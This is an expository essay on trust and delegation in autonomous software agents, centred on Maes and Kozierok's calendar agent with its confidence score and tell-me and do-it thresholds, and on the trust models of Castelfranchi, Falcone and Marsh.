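# Trust in autonomous software agents: confidence thresholds for acting without approval

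## Software agents, delegation and trust: the basic ideas

A software agent is a program that takes actions on a person's behalf without waiting for each command. Delegation means giving the agent a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. This raises the question of which actions the agent should take on its own and which should need the person's approval, meaning consent to a particular action or plan before the agent carries it out. In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, at the MIT Media Laboratory, proposed that an agent act alone when its confidence is high enough, and that users give it more freedom as they come to trust it. Their proposal depends on the ideas of trust, confidence and reliance, which people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech.

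*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a system that gives each person in an organisation a calendar with an agent attached. Invitations arrive as structured e-mail messages, and the person can accept, decline, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. The agent compares each new invitation with those it has already seen and predicts the person's reply. It can stay silent and leave the person to answer. It can show the predicted reply with its confidence and, if the person wants them, the past cases behind the prediction. Or it can send the reply itself and list it in a report for the person to read later.

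An agent that stays silent saves nobody any work. A suggestion takes a moment's attention, and Middleton (2002), in *Interface agents*, a review of the field, warns that an assistant that keeps interrupting with irrelevant offers adds to the user's workload. Still, the user can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a wrong reply reaches a colleague, who may rearrange her week around it. Suggestions also leave more room for error. Middleton reports results for MailCat, an agent that proposed folders for incoming mail. It was right 60 to 80% of the time when it offered one folder, and 80 to 98% of the time when it offered three. The user can choose among three folders, but an agent that files the message itself has to pick one.

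### From direct manipulation to indirect management

Most personal software of the time worked by direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects, dragging a file into a folder or typing an appointment into a slot, and sees the effect at once. Maes's 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database) describes this style as requiring the user "to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events". The user knows what the computer did because she did it, and she can usually undo it. But nothing gets done while she is attending to something else, and Maes saw that more untrained users were using computers, for a growing number of tasks.

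Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, wanted to add indirect management, a term they credit to Alan Kay, who developed much of the graphical interface at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Under indirect management, the person and the agent both start exchanges, watch for events and perform tasks, much as an executive and a personal assistant do. Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, had described agents as processes that serve as guide, coach and amanuensis (a secretary who takes dictation).

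The term "agent" draws on an old contrast between manipulating tools and managing people. Kay argued that people extend their reach in both ways, and that managing others means getting them to work towards a shared goal, according to Parry's summary in the blog post *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*. A hammer gives immediate feedback. With an agent, Kay thought, people most want to know how far they can trust it, and its power is a secondary concern.

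Maes's writings differ on how much direct manipulation should survive. The 1993 paper presents indirect management as a complement to it, but in her *Scientific American* essay "Intelligent Software", Maes wrote that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" if untrained consumers were to use computers and networks effectively. Ben Shneiderman, the leading advocate of direct manipulation, argued against her in public debates, published as Shneiderman and Maes (1997). Under either approach, the user no longer sees each operation as it happens. In remarks from 1995 that Elon University collected, Maes said that a delegated task never gets done quite the way one wants, but that delegation is the only way to cope with the amount of work.

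### Competence and trust

The 1994 article describes two problems in building such an agent, competence and trust. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course slides on the article, phrases them as questions. The first is how an agent acquires the knowledge to decide when to help the user, what to help with and how. The second is how the builder can guarantee that the user feels comfortable delegating tasks to the agent.

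Two older methods of building agents do badly on both competence and trust. In the first, users write the agent's rules themselves, as they did in Oval to sort their mail. Users had to notice that an agent would be useful, create it, express their knowledge in an abstract language and update the rules as their habits changed. The agent's competence therefore depends on the user's programming skill, and trusting it means trusting one's own code. In the second method, an engineer supplies the knowledge. UCEgo, an agent that helped people use the UNIX operating system, had a large store of facts about UNIX and its users' likely goals. Such a store takes enormous work to build and does not adapt to the individual. Users also have to deal with a program that somebody else instructed and whose limits they may not know.

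Maes's alternative was an agent that starts with very little knowledge and learns the rest by watching its user, taking corrections and explicit instruction, and consulting other users' agents. According to Maes and Kozierok, the work must involve a lot of repetition, or the agent has nothing to learn, and the repeated behaviour must differ between users, or an engineer might as well program it once for everybody.

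Learning was also supposed to help users trust agents. An agent whose abilities grow slowly gives its user time to understand how it makes decisions. It can also explain a suggestion in familiar terms, by pointing to earlier situations in which the user did the same thing.

The trust question, as the slides give it, has a gap, though. It asks about comfort, and a designer can make users comfortable without making the agent any good. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, reports that people more readily accept software whose manner resembles their own. Dominant users tend to like a program that tells them they should definitely do something, and submissive users one that says perhaps they should. Both programs could be giving the same bad advice. Maes and Kozierok clearly meant comfort to come from knowing how the agent behaves, and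 their design works towards that, but a builder who took the question literally could satisfy it just by matching the program's manner to the user's.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and confidence

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to failure. Their "agent" may be a machine or another person. These conditions are essential to the definition because users would not need to trust an agent that could not fail, or whose failure would do them no harm.

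Other researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition Lee and See describe as the most widely used, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Some equate trust with the act of taking the risk. Lee and See separate these ideas by arranging them in a sequence, borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a calendar user believes that the agent predicted most of her recent replies correctly, so she comes to expect that it will serve her well. She decides to let it answer invitations, then switches the function on. In this sequence trust is the expectation and reliance is the behaviour. *Trust Us*, which compares the two most cited definitions, adds a step between attitude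 and intention, in which the person weighs her trust against the risk she perceives. The same user, with the same opinion of her agent, might let it answer an invitation to lunch but answer an invitation to a job interview herself.

Maes and Kozierok expected users to delegate more as their trust grew. If trust is defined as the willingness to delegate, that expectation is nearly true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. If trust is defined as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, researchers can measure the two separately and see how closely they are correlated.

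An agent's trustworthiness is how well it serves the user's goals, regardless of what anyone believes about it. This depends on more than accuracy. Lee and See group the grounds for trust under performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). A scheduling agent could predict replies very well and still serve its user poorly if its maker had built it to favour meetings with paying advertisers.

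Kozierok and Maes write about the user's confidence in the agent's predictions, which is close to trust, and about the agent's confidence in a prediction, which is a number. Here, *confidence score* means the number. It is an estimate, made by the agent or by a program attached to it, of how likely a proposed action or answer is to be right. The calendar agent computes its score from how closely an invitation resembles earlier ones and how much the replies to those earlier ones agree. Users can set one threshold above which the agent makes suggestions and a higher one above which it acts alone.

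All four can come apart:

- A user may trust the agent and not rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who have no time to engage the automation, or for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone with her calendar already open may find it quicker to click "accept" herself.
- She may rely on it without trusting it. Somebody with eighty unanswered invitations may let the agent loose on them while expecting a few embarrassments, because the alternative is eighty late replies.
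- An agent may deserve trust and not get it. Lee and See cite operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.
- The confidence score may be high when the agent is about to make a mistake. Suppose the user has accepted every Thursday meeting for a year and began teaching on Thursdays this week. The past cases are close and unanimous, and they are out of date.
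- The score may be low when the agent is right. In Maes and Kozierok's design, an agent with only a few examples in memory will usually give a low score even if all of them point to the same reply, and that reply may be exactly what the user wants.

Parry describes a mismatch of this kind with a present-day assistant that drafted his e-mails. He always felt the need to adjust the drafts before sending them: "The AI was confident. I wasn't." He could not easily tell why their judgements differed, so he could not work out which one to correct.

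Reliance is also rarely all or nothing, as Lee and See acknowledge, although they treat it that way for simplicity. In an example from Kozierok and Maes, a user might let the agent reply unchecked only when its confidence score is high and the meeting is at least a certain time away, which would leave her time to correct a mistake.

### Overtrust and undertrust

Because trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a fact, they may not match. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do. In one of Lee and See's examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use "distrust" for the opposite error, trust that falls short of the agent's abilities. *Undertrust* is the better word here, since people also speak of distrusting things that deserve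 it. Overtrust tends to lead to what researchers call misuse, relying on automation when one should not, and undertrust to disuse, rejecting automation that would have helped.

A trusting or suspicious character does not fully explain either error. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured how inclined people were to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the people more inclined to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures and those less inclined detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this needs more study.

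A single level of trust in "the agent" can also be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Suppose that a calendar agent correctly predicts nine in ten of a user's replies to regular group meetings, but only six in ten of her replies to invitations from strangers. If she watches it handle the group meetings and then lets it answer every invitation, she overtrusts it with the strangers. If it then accepts a sales call she didn't want and she switches it off, she undertrusts it with the group meetings. She needs trust that varies with the task, which Lee and See call functional specificity. This is fairly easy to achieve with an agent that does only a few kinds of task.

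### What agents do in 2026

In 2026, agents edit code, run commands on their users' computers, send messages and buy goods, and one request can set off a long series of such actions. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes expected agents to have the authority to shop or to represent people in their absence, and asked whether users should answer for what their agents do. According to Parry, Kay predicted that agents would spread quickly where mistakes are easy to undo and slowly where they are not. A single coding task can include both kinds of action. The programmer can reverse an edit to a file in seconds if she has kept the earlier version, but she may never recover data that a mistaken command deletes, and she cannot unsend a message that a customer has read. She has to monitor all events again if the agent asks before every step, but if it never asks, she learns about the deleted data only afterwards.

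## The two-threshold rule of Maes and Kozierok

Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent compares its confidence in a predicted reply with two thresholds that the user sets. It stays silent if its confidence is below the lower threshold, suggests the reply if it is between the two, and sends the reply if it is above the higher one. The agent bases both the prediction and the confidence score on its record of the user's past actions.

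### How the agent predicts a reply

The agent stores what the user does in the calendar as situation-action pairs. In the version that Kozierok and Maes built, a situation consists of thirty-two details about a meeting, any meetings that conflict with it, and the user's schedule for that day and week. The action is what the user then did, such as accepting the meeting or asking for another time. The programmers chose the thirty-two details in advance and divided each numerical one, such as the time already booked that week, into a few ranges by hand.

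When a new invitation arrives, the agent measures its distance from each situation in memory by comparing the two detail by detail, multiplying each difference by a weight and adding up the results. The user's behaviour determines both the differences and the weights. Two values of a detail count as close if she has tended to do the same thing under both, so if she treats Monday and Tuesday invitations alike, the agent counts the two days as nearly the same. A detail gets a large weight if its value in the new invitation has gone with particular replies in the past. For example, if she almost always declines meetings on Fridays but shows no pattern on Wednesdays, the day of the week gets a large weight for a Friday invitation and a small one for a Wednesday invitation.

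The agent then takes the five nearest memories. Each counts as a vote for the action the user took on that occasion, and the vote is worth 1/d, where d is the distance between the memory and the new invitation. The agent predicts the action with the largest total. Suppose a colleague invites the user to a project meeting. Four of the five nearest memories are acceptances, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one is a refusal at distance 6. Acceptance gets 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 1.28, and refusal gets 1/6, or about 0.17, so the agent predicts that the user will accept.

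If the agent's prediction is wrong, it shows the user its reasons and asks whether it gave too much or too little importance to something, such as the person who called the meeting. The agent keeps ratings of how much each colleague and each topic matters to her, and it adjusts the relevant rating slightly based on her answer. For example, if she accepts an invitation that the agent expected her to decline, and says she did so because of who sent it, the agent raises the sender's rating, which affects its predictions about future invitations from that person.

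Kozierok and Maes took the basic method, memory-based learning, from Stanfill and Waltz (1986). Recomputing the weights is slow because it takes time proportional to the square of the number of memories, so the agent does it once a day, preferably overnight. Kozierok and Maes thought this meant the agent could not learn from anything until the next day. Maes and Kozierok give a more favourable account, in which each new pair goes into memory at once and only the weights are updated later. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the oldest pair, partly to save space and partly because the user's habits may have changed.

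At about the same time, a group at Carnegie Mellon University was building a calendar assistant that used a decision tree and a neural network to learn general rules. It predicted details such as a meeting's place and length. Kozierok and Maes claimed that their own agent might predict better because it kept every past case in full. They also pointed out that it could estimate how good each prediction was, which it would need to do before anyone could let it act alone.

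### The confidence score

The estimate is this formula:

confidence = (1 − (d_predicted / n_predicted) / (d_other / n_other)) × n_total / m

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of nearest memories that the agent consults, which is 5 here.
- d_predicted is the distance to the nearest memory in which the user took the predicted action.
- d_other is the distance to the nearest memory in which she took any other action.
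- n_predicted is the number of the five memories that show the predicted action and lie within a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12.
- n_other is the number of the five that show a different action and lie within the same maximum. The agent counts it as at least 1.
- n_total is n_predicted plus n_other.

If the result is negative, the agent replaces it with 0.

The term in brackets is close to 1 when the nearest memory in favour of the prediction is close, the nearest memory against it is far away, and the memories in favour outnumber those against. The fraction n_total/m lowers the score when few of the five memories are close enough to be informative.

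For the project meeting, d_predicted is 2, n_predicted is 4, d_other is 6 and n_other is 1. 2/4 is 0.5 and 6/1 is 6. The ratio of 0.5 to 6 is about 0.08, and subtracting it from 1 leaves about 0.92 in the brackets. All five memories lie within the maximum distance, so n_total/m is 1 and the score is about 0.92.

Now suppose somebody invites the user to a talk by a visitor. Three of the five nearest memories are acceptances, the closest at distance 4. One is a refusal at distance 5, and the last is too far away to count. The ratio is (4/3)/(5/1), or about 0.27. Subtracting it from 1 gives about 0.73, and multiplying by 4/5 gives a confidence of about 0.59. If the user has set the thresholds at 0.4 for suggesting and 0.8 for acting, the agent accepts the project meeting without asking her and suggests that she accept the talk.

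A score of zero usually means that the user has done several different things in similar situations. Suppose the nearest memory is an acceptance at distance 3, and the other four, starting at distance 4, are a mixture of refusals, requests for another time and partial attendance. Acceptance may still win the vote because it is the closest. But the ratio is (3/1)/(4/4), which is 3, so the term in brackets is −2 and the agent reports 0. (Both papers print the condition for this with the inequality the wrong way round. The score goes below zero when d_predicted/n_predicted is the larger of the two quantities.)

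An agent with few memories neither makes suggestions nor acts alone. Suppose it has watched the user answer a single invitation, which she accepted, and a similar one arrives. Its memory contains no other action, so d_other has no value, and the agent sets the term in brackets to 1. But it has only one of the five memories it looks for, so the fraction is 1/5 and the score is 0.2, or 0.4 if the agent counts n_other as 1 even here. Neither score is above the threshold for suggestions. With three similar acceptances the score would be 0.6, or 0.8 with the other count, which is enough for a suggestion but not for acting alone. The same fraction also prevents an experienced agent from making suggestions about unfamiliar invitations. If it remembers two hundred meetings but only one lies within the maximum distance, its score stays below 0.4.

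A new agent can start making suggestions sooner if it can draw on what other agents have learned. Maes's group later let agents consult each other. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted in Elon University's *Users will have less difficulty accepting agents*, Maes said that this made them learn faster. Each agent had been learning the same things separately, such as that messages from mailing lists matter less than personal mail.

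The score is a heuristic, although it looks like a probability. Kozierok and Maes explain which facts the formula takes into account, but they do not derive it from how often the agent is right, and the formula does not include the agent's past successes and failures. A score of 0.92 therefore does not imply that 92% of such predictions are correct. Somebody would have to count the correct predictions to find out whether the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of predictions that are correct.

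The formula also behaves unlike a probability because the term in brackets depends on the ratio of two distances, not on their size. If the nearest acceptance of a project meeting were at distance 3 and the refusal at distance 9, the score would again be 0.92, even though the invitation would be less like anything the agent had seen before.

The score can exceed 1. Kozierok and Maes define n_other as "the minimum of 1 or the number" of nearby memories that show a different action. Taken literally, this makes n_other zero when all five memories agree, so the formula divides by zero. They presumably meant that n_other is never less than 1, but then n_total is 6 in that case and n_total/m is 6/5. If the closest of five acceptances is at distance 2 and the nearest refusal in the whole memory is at distance 10, the score comes to 1.15. A user therefore could not reliably stop the agent from acting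 alone by setting her threshold for acting at 1.

### The tell-me and do-it thresholds

Maes and Kozierok call the lower threshold the tell-me threshold and the higher one the do-it threshold. When the score is above the tell-me threshold, the agent suggests the predicted action, and the user can accept it or do something else. When the score is above the do-it threshold, the agent acts without asking for approval. It records these actions and shows the user a report on request. If she finds a mistake, she can tell the agent not to do that again. One way the agent learns from this is by storing the right action as a new example.

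The user sets both thresholds separately for each type of action. Maes and Kozierok suggest that she might choose a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse. With do-it thresholds of 0.8 for acceptances and 0.95 for refusals, the agent would send an acceptance with a score of 0.92 but only suggest a refusal with the same score. They do not say how much higher the threshold should be, which would depend on how the harm from a mistake compares with the inconvenience of asking. They mention a similar 1992 proposal by Lerner, who worked on program editors, in which the computer chooses the thresholds.

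The rule in the 1993 paper omits a condition found in the paper on the calendar agent, that the meeting must be far enough off. Without that condition, a threshold that covers all acceptances treats them alike, although whether the user can reverse one depends on the meeting as well as on the type of action. She can withdraw from next month's seminar with a short apology, but if the agent accepts a meeting that starts in ten minutes, she may not find out until it is over.

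Below the tell-me threshold, the agent still makes a prediction, which the user can look at. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen shows her what the agent is doing. The face looks unsure when the agent has a prediction below the threshold, and pleased if that prediction then matches what she does. A surprised face appears when she turns down a suggestion. A user who glances at the corner now and then can get some idea of how good the agent's predictions are before she lets it interrupt her with them or act on them.

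When the agent's confidence falls between the two thresholds, it proposes an action and the user decides. She gets most of her evidence about whether to let the agent act from this range, because here she compares its predictions with her own choices. Maes and Kozierok also meant the user to choose the threshold above which the agent acts on its own, vary it between actions and change it later. People often shorten the rule to say that an agent acts on its own once its confidence passes a threshold, which omits the middle range and makes the threshold sound like a fixed property of the agent.

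Maes kept both thresholds in her 1994 article. A University of Waterloo course summary of her agents describes the do-it and tell-me thresholds as settings that adjust the agent's autonomy. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2007) attribute a tell-me threshold to her e-mail agent. The Brandeis slides on the article cover competence and trust but do not mention the thresholds.

Trust enters the rule only through the user, who can lower the do-it threshold as she comes to trust the agent. This is the gradual delegation that Maes and Kozierok describe, and Maes told *Wired* that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time". But the agent can also gain freedom while the thresholds stay fixed. As its memory fills up, more of its scores rise above 0.8, and it answers more invitations by itself. The user may have set the threshold in the first week, when the agent rarely reached it, and not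 thought about it since. By the third month the agent may be answering half of her invitations under a rule she agreed to, even though she never decided to trust it more.

In *Scientific American*, Maes also described a different way for an agent to get permission. An e-mail agent notices that its user always forwards messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, and offers to do this automatically. The user can understand the offer and accept or refuse it. When she sets a do-it threshold, however, she agrees in advance to any action the agent scores above it, and she may not be able to say which actions that includes. The 1993 paper has an example of each kind of permission but does not discuss the difference.

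### Simulated meetings and later tests

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on simulated data to cover several months of meetings in a short time. They invented a research group with a professor, her director, three graduate students and three undergraduates. Most members resembled real people, and a few were made up to add variety. Each had a regular timetable and preferred meeting times. Kozierok and Maes then wrote a series of meeting requests, decided how each person would answer, and fed the requests and answers to seven agents, recording each agent's predictions and confidence levels.

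Maes and Kozierok left out the first five predictions of each agent, which were essentially random. After those, wrong predictions became much less frequent, confidence in the correct predictions began to rise, and confidence in the wrong ones stayed quite low. They report that the agents had high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of their incorrect ones. They present the results as graphs, without error rates, so a user does not learn what proportion of actions above a given do-it threshold would have been mistakes.

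Some of the simulated people, including two with especially complex and idiosyncratic habits, were harder for their agents to learn. Another had fairly unusual preferences, but her dislike of weekly meetings helped her agent. It received many similar requests instead of one invitation to a standing meeting, which gave it more examples of what mattered to her. The experimenters twice asked the agents to schedule a meeting of the whole group, and the agents found a time in both cases. The second meeting time was inconvenient for two people, but a check by hand found no better one.

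The test gives some support to the score, which separated most of the right predictions from most of the wrong ones even though its formula does not include past successes. But the simulated users were unusually easy to learn from, because their answers followed from characteristics the experimenters had assigned to them. Real people change their minds and accept meetings they meant to decline. Maes and Kozierok expected such inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning, but thought the agents would still become competent in a reasonable time.

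The simulation also left out most of what the rule is about, since no agent sent a reply that affected anyone and no user had to decide whether to trust an agent. Kozierok and Maes drew possible thresholds on one agent's graph after its run, when they could see where the wrong predictions fell. A real user has to set a threshold before knowing which predictions will be wrong. Kozierok and Maes did intend to show users such graphs, which would at least let them see how the agent had done so far.

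Kozierok and Maes had yet to run trials with real people when they wrote their paper. By the time of Maes and Kozierok's 1993 paper, they were testing the calendar agent on people in their own office, whom they planned to observe and interview, and were about to begin testing the e-mail agent.

The e-mail agent used the same method. It recorded each message's sender and recipients, the words in its subject line, and whether the user had read or answered it. From this the agent learned to sort messages into folders and mark those that needed a reply. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995) describes a version called Maxims that worked with Eudora, a popular e-mail program. Once trained, Maxims showed its recommended action for each message in an extra column. The article does not mention Maxims acting on its own.

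Users could also teach the e-mail agent by example. To have it file everything from one colleague, a user could create a dummy message with only the sender filled in and drag it into a folder. The agent would then store an example that matched any message from that person. But this adds only one memory, and the confidence formula gives a low score when only one memory out of five is nearby. The agent's confidence may therefore be too low for it to act, even though the user has told it exactly what she wants. Maes and Kozierok said they had not settled how the agent should treat such examples.

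Schiaffino and Amandi (2006), in *Polite Personal Agents*, later ran a comparison that tested the general idea of using confidence to determine what an agent does. They observed that users want different kinds of help with different problems. For example, if a user tries to schedule a Saturday meeting with a participant who never attends on Saturdays, the agent could warn the user, propose another date or say nothing. Their program, WATSON, learns from the user's reactions to earlier help whether she wants a warning, a suggestion or an action in a given situation, and whether she wants the agent to interrupt her. If it has learned nothing about the situation, it uses confidence instead.

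They compared WATSON with a method that relied on confidence alone, which they attributed to Maes's 1994 article. The comparison used 39 sets of calendar data, each with 30 to 125 exchanges between a user and an agent. It covered four situations, including overlapping events and too little time to travel between meetings. On average, WATSON chose the right kind of help about 70% of the time, and the confidence-based method about 60%. The difference was clearest when a problem was frequent and the user wanted only a warning. Because the problem was familiar, the confidence-based agent was confident about how to solve it, so it proposed a solution or carried one out. When such problems were rare, the two methods behaved similarly.

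These numbers also come from data that Schiaffino and Amandi constructed from interviews with 12 people about their preferences. They counted an action as right if it matched what the person had asked for, and nobody worked with either agent during the comparison. Stated preferences may not be very reliable either: in their survey of 42 people, 40% could not name situations in which they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. The 60% figure also does not measure how the two-threshold rule performs when a user has adjusted it. A higher do-it threshold would have prevented some of the unwanted actions, but not all of them, because the confidence-based agent could be right about what the user would do and still be wrong about whether she wanted help doing it.

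### What the rule assumes

For the two-threshold rule to work well, four things have to be true:

- The score has to be informative. At a minimum, predictions with high scores must be right more often than predictions with low ones. The simulation suggests that this held for invented users with steady habits. It can fail when habits change, as with the user who began teaching on Thursdays.
- The thresholds have to be in the right place. The user needs some idea of how often the agent is wrong at each level of confidence and how much the mistakes would cost her. A graph of past predictions helps, but one agent's graph in the simulation covered only about fifty predictions, and few of those could have fallen close to any particular threshold.
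- Permission has to follow confidence. The rule lets the agent act because it can predict what the user would do. She may still want to reply to some invitations herself, such as one from an old friend, however predictable her answer is.
- The user has to review well when the agent asks her. Between the two thresholds, her judgement is the only protection against a wrong suggestion, and above the do-it threshold she has to read the report to find mistakes.

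Careless approval can also raise the agent's confidence in its mistakes. When a user accepts a suggestion, the calendar agent stores her acceptance exactly as if she had chosen the action herself. In the earlier example of the visitor's talk, the agent suggested accepting with a score of 0.59. Suppose the three acceptances in memory are at distances 4, 6 and 8, and the user would have declined on reflection, but she is busy and clicks "accept". The next week she gets an invitation to a very similar talk, at distance 1 from the one she just accepted. Her careless click is now the nearest memory, and it replaces the most distant of the old five in the calculation. There are now four acceptances and one refusal, the ratio is (1/4)/(5/1), and the score is 0.95, so the agent accepts without asking.

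## Whether people must trust an agent before they delegate to it

Maes and Kozierok expected users to give an agent more freedom as they came to trust it. A stronger claim is that people have to trust an agent before they delegate to it at all. The argument goes like this:

1. Delegating a task exposes the user to the agent's errors.
2. People accept that exposure only if they expect the agent to do well.
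3. To expect this of an agent that could fail is to trust it.
4. So people delegate only to agents they trust.

The claim that people must trust an agent before they delegate to it can be about what people do or what they should do. If it is about what they do, one person who knowingly delegates to an agent she doesn't trust is a counterexample. If it is about what they should do, her case counts against the claim only if she was right to delegate, and she may have made a mistake.

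### The beliefs behind delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust the "mental counter-part of delegation". Someone who delegates relies on another agent for a step in her own plan, and trust is the state of mind that goes with this. It consists mainly of beliefs that the other agent can do the task (competence), that it will do it (disposition), and that she needs its help or is at least better off with it (dependence). If the other agent has a mind, she also has to believe that it intends to do the task and won't change its mind halfway.

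A calendar program has no mind, but Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that people can trust things without minds. *Principles of trust for MAS* (Falcone, 1998) starts with people's reliance on objects and tools, then turns to trust between people. With a software agent, the belief about willingness becomes a belief about what the program will do with its abilities, such as whether it will favour its maker's advertisers. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) uses the same two beliefs, competence and willingness, for the reverse case, in which a program has to decide whether to rely on a person.

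Castelfranchi and Falcone think that trust is more than an estimate of the agent's chance of success. They concede that if it were only a probability, the economist Williamson would be right that the word "trust" adds nothing to talk of risk in business dealings. But they think people with the same estimate can reasonably decide differently, depending on where the estimate comes from. Suppose a user thinks her agent has a 0.9 chance of choosing the right reply, but the office mail server has only a 0.8 chance of delivering it in time. Her overall estimate is 0.72, and it would be the same if the two numbers were swapped. She might delegate in the first case and not in the second, and she would fix different things in each.

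They calculate a degree of trust by multiplying together the person's confidence that the agent has the opportunity to do the task, that it has the ability, and that it will do it. If all three are 0.9, the degree of trust is about 0.73. This calculation assumes that the three are independent, which is doubtful because they also describe how a person's view of the circumstances can change her view of the agent.

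Someone who trusts an agent highly may still not delegate to it, because she must also accept the remaining risk. People differ in how much risk they will accept, and some possible damage may be too great for her however unlikely it is. She needs less trust in the agent in surroundings where little can go wrong. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore hold that delegation requires enough trust for the risk involved, which may be very little when the risk is small.

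### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, tried to calculate how much trust is enough. His thesis is about artificial agents deciding whether to cooperate with one another, but he meant the formulas to help with discussing human trust too. He distinguishes general trust in another agent from situational trust, which is trust for a particular job. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, for instance, but not to fly the plane. The numbers run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. The two main formulas are:

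situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the job matters to it at the time. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of an online textbook on trust, describes this as comparing how much trust you have with how much you need.

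In Marsh's example, two agents, y and z, each have a piece of furniture that is too heavy for one to move. For y, the utility of moving his piece is 0.8, the importance is 0.5 and his general trust in z, averaged over past dealings, is 0.63. His situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.25. He puts the risk at 0.4 and z's competence at 0.7, so the threshold is 0.4/(0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5, or about 0.15. Because his situational trust is above the threshold, y accepts z's help.

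Marsh says that an important job calls for more trust, because getting it wrong would be bad. His formulas don't have this effect, because importance multiplies both the situational trust and the threshold and so cancels out. As long as competence plus trust is positive, y cooperates whenever utility × trust × (competence + trust) is greater than the risk. Here the product is 0.67 and the risk is 0.4, so y would accept z's help at any importance above zero if his other estimates stayed the same. In Marsh's alternative for urgent jobs, the threshold is divided by importance, so a more important job makes y more willing to cooperate.

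The formulas also go wrong when y distrusts z. Suppose his trust is −0.6, he puts z's competence at 0.2 and the risk at 0.5, and utility and importance are still 0.8 and 0.5. The threshold is 0.5/(−0.4) × 0.5, or about −0.63. His situational trust is −0.24, which is above the threshold, so he cooperates with somebody he distrusts and thinks incompetent. Doubling the risk lowers the threshold to −1.25, which makes him even more willing. Marsh lists cases of this kind, calls them nonsensical, and suggests going back to his earlier formula, which left trust out of the threshold. With that formula and the original risk of 0.5, the threshold would be 1.25 and y would refuse.

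Marsh's work remains useful for the idea that the trust a person needs rises with the risk and falls as the other agent becomes more competent. He ran his experiments on simple artificial agents, so they don't show whether people actually decide this way.

### How this differs from the do-it threshold

Marsh's threshold is a minimum for the delegator's trust in another agent, which the delegator checks before handing over the job. Maes's do-it threshold is a minimum for the agent's confidence in a single action, which the agent checks every time an invitation arrives. The two are easy to confuse because both set a minimum for going ahead. Marsh calculates his threshold from risk and competence, while Maes lets the user set hers.

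A user could therefore first have to decide whether she trusts the calendar agent enough to let it answer invitations at all. If she does, the agent still only suggests accepting the visitor's talk, because the talk scores below her do-it threshold. If she doesn't trust it that much, a high score for the project meeting shouldn't change her mind unless she has found that the agent is usually right when it gives such scores.

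The do-it threshold also means that she only has to trust the agent's predictions about the invitations it will answer without asking, not its predictions in general. Suppose the agent is right about only seven invitations in ten, but nearly all of its mistakes have low scores. She would be unwise to let it answer everything, but she could sensibly let it answer the invitations it scores above 0.8.

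### Delegating without trust

The first premise, that delegation exposes the user to the agent's errors, is probably true. Deutsch, whose work on trust dates from the 1950s, used the word only when the harm from failure would exceed the benefit of success. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that anyone who delegates risks at least the time they put in and the opportunities they passed up. A user who checks every draft before it goes out may risk only a few minutes, so she is still exposed but needs hardly any trust.

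The second premise is much weaker. Marsh himself gives a case in which y doesn't trust z enough, but both are under strict orders to move the furniture. General trust is now 0.25 and importance is 0.85, so situational trust is 0.17, below the threshold of 0.243. Marsh describes competence and risk as unchanged at 0.8 and 0.3, although they were 0.7 and 0.4 in the first example. With the earlier values, the threshold would be 0.36 and y would be further from trusting z. Since y can't refuse, Marsh suggests that y set up a "safety net", such as watching z throughout, moving the two pieces a little at a time in turn, or threatening to tell others if z cheats.

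An agent may work with another it doesn't trust even without being ordered to. Marsh mentions that y might work with z because he wants to get on with painting the room, or because z is the least bad partner available. The basic formulas assume that the agent is free to refuse, and they leave out the consequences of refusing.

Castelfranchi and Falcone would probably not accept the furniture case as delegation without trust. They think surveillance or a contract doesn't replace trust, because relying on either is another kind of trust. On this view, y trusts the safety net. That seems right, since he expects the arrangement to work. But if any reason for expecting success counts as trust, then delegation requires trust by definition, and this doesn't answer the original question of whether y trusts z.

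Lack of time produces a similar case. Suppose the user with eighty unanswered invitations has time for only twenty. She expects the agent to answer 36 of the other sixty correctly and 24 wrongly. If she doesn't use it, all sixty people get a late reply. If she thinks a wrong reply is twice as bad as a late one, the agent's 24 mistakes are as bad as 48 late replies, which is better than sixty. So she delegates, even though she expects the agent to get two replies in five wrong. If she thought a wrong reply was three times as bad, the mistakes would be as bad as 72 late replies, and she would do better not to delegate.

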